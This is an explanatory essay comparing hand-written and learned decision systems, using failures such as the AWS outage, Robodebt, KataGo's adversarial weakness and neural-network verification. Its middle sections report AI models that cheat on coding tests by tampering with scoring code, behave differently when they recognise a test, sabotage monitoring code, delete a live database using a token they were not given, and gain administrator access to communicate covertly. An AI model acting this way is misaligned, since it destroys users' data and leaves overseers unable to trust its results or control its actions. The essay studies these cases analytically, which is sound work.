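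Amazon's published summary of the incident traces the failure to two parts of its automation. A Planner regularly writes new plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three identical Enactors, in separate data centres, put those plans into effect, so that the work continues if one of them fails. That night two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and began applying it, but ran unusually slowly.
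2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own, including the one now in use. This removed every address from the record.

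Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which process acts first. Each step was reasonable on its own, and someone reading the check or the clean-up rule separately could have missed the problem. The deletion also left the automation in a state that prevented any Enactor from repairing the record. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

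Other services took much longer to recover. AWS's system for managing its physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage, and it became overloaded restoring all the connections at once. A separate health check then removed working machines from service because their network settings hadn't arrived. Full recovery took until the following afternoon. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports, covering services from Snapchat to British banks, and the risk analysis firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

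This was an implementation error, since the automation was supposed to keep the record pointing at working machines. A second check just before each write would have stopped the slow Enactor, and a runtime monitor that blocked empty records would have prevented the outage. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections.

### When every copy fails together

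Robodebt and MiDAS each repeated one mistake across a whole population. Suppose 500 caseworkers each decide 800 files a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the law. On average, five will misread it and get 4,000 files wrong. Now suppose one program decides all 400,000 files, with a 1 per cent chance that its rule misstates the law. The average is still 4,000 wrong files a year, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none are wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all 400,000 are.

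An appeals office can plan for 4,000 mistakes a year but not for 400,000. Caseworkers' mistakes are also easier to notice than a program's, because people in similar situations get different answers. A program gives them all the same answer, which can look fair.

The AWS copies failed differently, with one undoing the other's work rather than both making the same mistake at once. Running spare copies protected against a broken data centre but also made the race condition possible. Copying spreads mistakes in learned policies too. Gradual release helps with both hand-written and learned policies, but only if somebody checks the early results before continuing.

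These systems also produced errors faster than people could correct them. If just one in ten of Robodebt's weekly letters led to a dispute, staff would have had 104,000 disputes a year, five times the number of files they used to review. When tribunal members overturned averaged debts, the department recalculated those cases but kept using the rule. Michigan gave claimants 30 days to object, but took until August 2017 to finish reviewing findings that went back to 2013.

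Even with the same rule, both agencies could have reduced the harm by waiting to collect until a person had confirmed the debt. A wrong calculation would then have led to a worrying letter rather than the loss of a tax refund. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the government not pursue debts under review or dispute unless the law expressly allowed it.

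### Robodebt's flaw was visible from the start

Robodebt's rule was so easy to understand that government lawyers objected to it before the program existed. The Commission's account shows how often others repeated the warning:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging fitted the law | Officials told ministers that the law would need to change, then left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
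| December 2016 | Australia's main welfare association told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked critics |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors said in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | The department never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for a debt under challenge in court | The department sought more advice |
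| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone in November |

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first settlement, said it should have been obvious that many recipients don't have a stable income. A learned score would have given the lawyers less to object to in 2014, so the rule's readability did provide an early chance to stop the scheme, but the officials with the power to stop it didn't take that chance.

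Having readable rules may even have helped Robodebt survive. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the program's business rules and concluded that they accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. Similarly, the Dutch court long supported the all-or-nothing rule, and officials could point to that clear rule and treat its results as what the law required.

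Some officials hid what they knew, so misplaced trust doesn't fully explain Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked admissible evidence.

The people who received the bills couldn't read the rule, because their debt notices didn't explain the calculation. The tribunal also didn't publish its first-level decisions against averaging, so each person had to discover the flaw alone. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

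## How do learned policies fail in ways that written rules do not?

Robodebt applied the same faulty rule to everyone, and people who read the rule could see what was wrong. A learned policy can also repeat one mistake in every copy, but it can fail in other ways too, such as cheating on its tests or learning a goal that nobody meant to teach it. Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then, often by reinforcement learning, to complete tasks such as writing software. An agent here is a language model that can also take actions, such as running commands on a computer.

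### Cheating on coding tasks

The warehouse cart that learned to clip pallets with its side was an example of reward hacking. Early real cases were about as simple. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building more powerful AI, but the review relies mostly on other groups' measurements.

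METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases that look less accidental. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to check o3's against. o3's program searched the running scoring software for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

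o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suspects that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks were also harder. METR probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat. It ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat.

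| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Alzheimer's researchers will use the result, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each row covers only 20 runs, so the differences between rows could easily be chance. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money for a higher score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

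The UK's AI Security Institute gave five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with set rules. All five cheated in some runs, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying, reached internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

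In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a lot, at least in tests.

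A low rate of cheating may also mean that the model has recognised the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a set of tempting tasks, a third of the rate for the next best model. On one task, it cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same addition lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

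A person can write a rule that exploits a gap in how it is scored, but the rule won't find the gap on its own. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained hand-written software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then, as regulators revealed in 2015. On the road the cars polluted far more than the law allowed. Somebody at Volkswagen had to decide to cheat, and the decision left code that investigators could find, whereas o3 went looking for the answer without anybody at OpenAI having to decide that it should.

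### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can change how a model behaves in other situations. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew allowed those cheats. After learning to cheat, the model also became more likely to deceive people and disrupt monitoring, although nobody had rewarded it for either. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

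Rogero notes that further training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A tester who only chatted with the model would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that it was allowed to cheat worked better. It still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly didn't follow. Researchers don't understand well why this works, and later studies found gaps in the method. The experiment was also partly artificial, because the researchers had supplied the descriptions of the cheats.

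Written systems have no close equivalent. A new rule in R1, the program that configured DEC's computers, could take over cases from an older rule, but only cases that matched the new rule's conditions. When Boeing let MCAS move the tail further, the rest of the aircraft's software did not become more aggressive.

### Learning the wrong goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Outside its training conditions, the policy is still competent but pursues that goal instead of the intended one.

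*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin.

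More training of the same kind would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023), which followed the same method, used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play, but in every level "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. Varying the coin's position did help in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But designers can only remove a coincidence like this if they have noticed it.

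A similar coincidence arises in training language models, where the answer the user wants is usually also the one the grading software scores highest. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to separate the two. They used extra training to teach versions of o3 what users wanted, what developers wanted and what the grader would score highly, and then made these conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed, according to Rogero. This is probably the closest thing in a language model to moving the coin. The result could equally count as a tendency towards reward hacking, since the training did reward whatever satisfied the grader.

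Another of Rogero's examples involved no reinforcement learning. Researchers trained image models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some hospitals had more cases than others, so the models learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but it fits better in this section because the labels were correct and the models learned something that happened to correlate with them.

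A hand-written rule such as "run right until you reach the wall" would miss the same coins as the learned policy. The selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash was also hand-written and had much the same fault, because it treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. But a reviewer could read the coin rule and notice that it never mentions a coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out what their agent had learned.

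### A superhuman Go program that loses to a trick

A learned policy can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that stays hidden until somebody searches for it. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo. A later version won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs can beat the adversarial policy.

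The adversarial policy lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the policy's own groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late and loses the whole ring. The trick is simple enough that a strong amateur learned it and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, alternating many rounds of new attacks with retraining, and replacing its network with a different type, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, and some form of the ring trick still worked against each. Go ought to be a favourable case for defenders, because KataGo normally plays far above human level and guarding against attacks shouldn't require playing worse in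 normal games.

The 97 per cent figure is for opponents that have trained against this particular network, not for everyday use, so it matters most where somebody gains from the system's mistakes, as in trading or fraud detection.

Hand-written software also has hidden weaknesses, and criminals constantly search for them. The Airbus A330's filter failed only when false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, a trigger at least as obscure as the ring of stones that beats KataGo. The Airbus flaw was easier to repair, because removing the filter's 1.2-second memory fixed it. KataGo's developers could not find any one part to remove, and training on known examples left the program open to similar attacks. Go offers no fair comparison between the two approaches, because no hand-written program ever played at a professional level.

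### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Copies of written code share the same bugs from the start. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents can also pick up faults from each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the predictions and analysis.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In many experiments, agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted. These rates come from several different experiments:

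| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had assessed the cheat and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record on the last one | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
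| Network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

One explanation is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. A sentence implying permission could also be enough to prompt cheating without an example to copy. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. But a cheat in the record also shows agents a method that works, which probably explains why so many copied one that the reviewer had rejected.

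Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was marked as accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 per cent without them.

The results may not apply to all agents. The model gpt-5.6-luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents tested, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every problem also had a faulty test, which is rarer in ordinary work. Cheating does not seem to carry over reliably to new problems, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

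The closest equivalent among written systems is a computer worm, which also spreads from machine to machine. But a worm spreads because somebody wrote it to do so, whereas all of Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat. Knight's eighth server ran Power Peg because it still had the old code, and the other seven could not have picked up the fault by reading its orders.

### The agent that deleted PocketOS's database

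According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that car rental businesses rely on for software. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The AI agent was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. Instead of asking for help, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the database and its backups with a single command. PocketOS and its customers faced 30 hours of disruption, according to the AI Incident Database.

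Nobody had told the agent to delete anything or to use that token, so those choices came from the learned policy, but people had set the permissions that made those choices so damaging. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and its founder said the company did not know it could also delete databases, according to The Daily WTF. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a delete command sent directly by software took effect at once.

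With a narrower token, the agent's attempt to delete the database would have failed with an error, and a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. But an ordinary script with the same token would probably have done no harm, because nobody would have written a line telling it to delete the database. The accident required both the agent's decision and the excessive permissions. Railway eventually recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

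An earlier accident of this kind happened in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The user had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent evidently could still make them.

We can't calculate a failure rate from such reports, because nobody counts the sessions that go well. Transluce, a research group, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. According to figures Rogero cites, nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case, which is a high rate for a tool that people use many times a day.

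### Eurisko's undeserved credit

Reward hacking doesn't require a neural network. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko out of heuristics (rules of thumb) written in readable symbols. Lenat wrote the first ones, and the program created more by modifying them. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, which was meant to rise when it contributed to a valuable discovery. The program's reasoning is easy to follow in Lenat (1981), the log of one run. For the task of finding examples of perfect squares, the log lists a priority (825), a reason in English and the heuristic that deserves credit, H7.

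One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first tell why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this sort of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics could modify the program's own code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

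The same kind of search also produced real successes. Eurisko designed fleets for a spaceship wargame, and Lenat used them to win the national championship in 1981 and 1982, although experienced players thought the fleets looked absurd.

The Eurisko case suggests that reward hacking comes from searching for a high score, whatever form the policy takes. The trading algorithms that learned to hold back from competing used plain tables, and the first version of ACAS X reversed its advice too often because its penalties did too little to discourage reversals. A hand-written rule can fail in the same way once a program starts revising it to raise a score. Learning the wrong goal doesn't require a neural network either. A decision tree fitted to the X-rays could also have relied on which hospital an image came from, although someone reading the tree might have noticed.

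Large language models differ from H59 mainly in how much they can do with an opportunity. H59 had one trick, in a program its author knew well. o3 read scoring software written by other people and wrote new code to defeat it, and the PocketOS agent searched files for a token nobody had told it to use.

### One wrong act or one wrong aim

The most serious argument against learned policies is that a capable one with a wrong aim may look for new ways to achieve it, including in situations its designers never considered. A broken written rule repeats the same wrong act until somebody switches it off.

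Rogero describes a similar case at OpenAI in 2026, when models spent more than two months of training exploiting an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Power Peg also came back after a failed repair, but only because Knight's technicians reactivated it by mistake.

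The argument so far is about how hard each kind of failure is to contain, not how much harm it has done. MCAS only ever pushed the nose down, but it contributed to 346 deaths. METR considered o3's cheating relatively benign because it was obvious and o3's output described it openly. METR was more concerned that developers who penalise every cheat they detect may train models to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

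Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers didn't intend, is low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

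A defender of learned policies can reply that the same breadth often helps. The CoinRun agent that had seen coins in only a fifth of each level could find them in the rest. In the driving tests, the partly learned planner FlowDrive\* handled jaywalkers much better than the mostly hand-written PDM-Closed, though a purely learned planner did far worse than either. MYCIN would have treated cholera with an antibiotic alone, which a language model trained on medical texts would be unlikely to do.

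When no rule covers a situation, a written system does whatever its author made the default. A script with PocketOS's login problem would probably have stopped with an error, which would have been safe. MYCIN had a less safe default, because it could only identify an unfamiliar bacterium as one on its list.

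## Is written code easier to check than a learned policy?

An engineer can check a policy before anyone relies on it by reading it, testing it or proving something about how it will behave. Hand-written code is easier to read and to prove things about than a learned policy, at least while the code is small, but it is hardly any easier to test.

### A false lesson about asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model, which learned if-then rules from patients' records, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive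 care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network rated the patient who died as the higher risk 86 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at lower risk than they were. The logistic regression model had learned the same false asthma rule, but a person could fix it by changing one number.

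Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, so someone who knew enough medicine to see that the rule was false had to read it. Developers usually test such a model on patients from the same records who were left out of training, and the asthmatic patients among them would also have had intensive care. A model with the false rule would therefore have scored better than one without it.

Nobody wrote the asthma rule by hand, so the case supports readable models, whether they are hand-written or learned. Readable models can also be accurate. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate graph for each of 46 characteristics, plus ten for pairs of characteristics. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. That improvement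 closed most of the gap with neural networks on that dataset.

The new model also contained the asthma pattern. It rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk too, possibly for the same reason. The 1990s rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. People who read its rules therefore had no warning that the neural network had probably learned those misleading patterns as well.

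### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* argues from cases like this that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read. Many developers instead keep an unreadable model and add a second, simpler one to explain its decisions. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. She also argues that a readable model can usually be about as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. In one of her examples, a list of three learned rules using only age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that can draw on more than a hundred factors.

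Three rules are easy to read, but R1 had thousands, and few people really understood the rules of TCAS. Rudin's argument is consistent with this, because it supports models that designers deliberately keep simple and doesn't support a large rule base just because people wrote it.

Readers can miss mistakes even in a simple model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing when its estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The asthma rule was easier to catch because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

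### How many hours of testing are enough?

Testing doesn't require anyone to understand the policy. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If testers see no failures in T hours, they can rule out any failure rate λ that would have made such a run very unlikely. The probability of seeing no failures is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The testers can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T. After a thousand hours without a failure, that is about one failure per 333 hours.

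Aviation's limit for software is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure to show by testing alone that software meets this limit, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year in total, so they would need 40 years if every aircraft ran the same software.

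*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. For six programs, Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the fall in failure rate as programmers removed bugs, then extended it to the target. By this estimate, finding the last bug that must be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

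Testing takes much less time for systems that make decisions infrequently. Flight controls handle about ten inputs a second. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take about 16 months. Checking whether each answer was right would usually take longer than running the test.

Nothing in the 3/T formula depends on how the policy was made. A million clean hours support the same claim for a written rule, a computed table or a neural network, as long as certain conditions hold:

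- The test inputs must be typical of those in use. KataGo could win a million ordinary games and still lose to the ring trick.
- The tests must run every function that could run in service. Knight's router might have passed years of tests that never switched on Power Peg.
- The system must behave the same way when it is being tested. Volkswagen's hand-written software did not, and some language models cheat less when told they are in a benchmark.
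- The system must not change. Strictly, every update sets T back to zero.

Written code has a modest advantage on the last condition. After a small edit, an engineer can sometimes show that the rest of the program is unaffected and that the earlier test hours still count, which is harder to argue after retraining a network. But programmers can be wrong about which code an edit affects, as Knight's were when they moved the share counter.

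### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Running several programs and using the majority output might get around these limits. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

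Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases on average, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They don't blame the specification for these errors.

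The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and it doesn't show that voting is useless. But it means engineers can't multiply the failure rates of separate programs to get a tiny combined rate. They would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which takes as much testing as before.

### What the proof of seL4 covers

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would try. The best-known proof about hand-written code is for seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that shares a computer's memory and processor among all the others. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) presents a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code match a formal specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel will never crash or write outside its own memory. Testing and early use had already found 16 defects in the C code,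 and work on the proof found another 144.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. Researchers later showed that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. They also proved that, under the specification, one program cannot read or alter another's data without permission. The proofs do not protect against a faulty chip or rule out timing leaks, where one program learns something from how long another takes.

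The work took about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on general tools and methods. It produced about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C. At the same rate, proving the 300,000 lines of driving code that Tesla replaced would have taken about 700 person-years. Almost all hand-written software therefore runs without a proof of this kind.

### Proving something about a neural network

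Neural networks can be proved to have some properties too. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose the warehouse cart has a tiny network with two such units, which turns the distance *d* in metres into a braking score:

score = max(0, 4 − *d*) − max(0, 2 − 2*d*)

The cart brakes if the score is at least 1, and an engineer wants to prove that it brakes at every distance from 0 to 2 metres. Over that range, the first unit gives between 2 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. The score must then be between 0 and 4, which isn't precise enough. So the verifier splits the second unit into two cases:

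- Up to 1 metre, the unit is on. The score is (4 − *d*) − (2 − 2*d*) = 2 + *d*, which is at least 2.
- From 1 to 2 metres, the unit is off. The score is 4 − *d*, which is also at least 2.

The cart therefore always brakes in this range, and checking two cases was enough to prove this for infinitely many distances. The first unit is always on, so it didn't need to be split into cases. With 300 units there could be as many as 2^300 cases, so a practical verifier has to avoid most of the splits.

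In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked neural networks built for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. The system's lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each could replace it in less than 3 megabytes. Their program, also called Reluplex, searched for any input that would make a network break a stated property.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
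|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the penalty score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved on 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated action | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved on all |
| Consistent advice in six specific situations | 1 each | Proved for 4, violated for 1, ran out of time on 1 |

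The violation in the last row was a real fault in the network. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have either continued that advice or given the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and so contradicted the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already suggested the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

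For the 35 violations in the second row, however, the stated property was wrong. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

### How far neural verification has come

The methods have since become much faster. A yearly competition tests them on a shared set of problems. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It calculates bounds and splits cases, as in the cart example, but runs on graphics chips.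 The ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each.

The competition's networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified for the large ones are usually narrow. A typical property is that the network gives one particular photograph the same label if every pixel changes slightly. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters in the problems that cover every state a controlled system could be in. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appear in several problem sets, but they are hard to verify, so one set uses transformers shrunk to about 70,000 parameters. Leading language models are millions of times larger than that, and nobody has written a formal specification of what they should do.

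Verifiers often cannot prove that a network will still label an image correctly after a small change to the image. Ladner and colleagues report that one network labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0 per cent of images that the correct label would survive any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent.

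The verifiers also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a required counterexample, and the winner gave one. The program that runs a network can also behave differently from the mathematical network, because computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that existing methods can't rule out faults in the software itself. The seL4 proof is more trustworthy in this respect, since a small, well-studied program checked every step. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

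### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that a system meets its specification, so it can't help if the specification is wrong. Even if Boeing had proved that MCAS met its requirements, MCAS would still have pushed the nose down when one sensor failed. The seL4 specification is about 4,900 lines long, so reading it takes a lot of work. The later security proofs help by checking the specification against simpler statements, such as that one program can't read another's data without permission.

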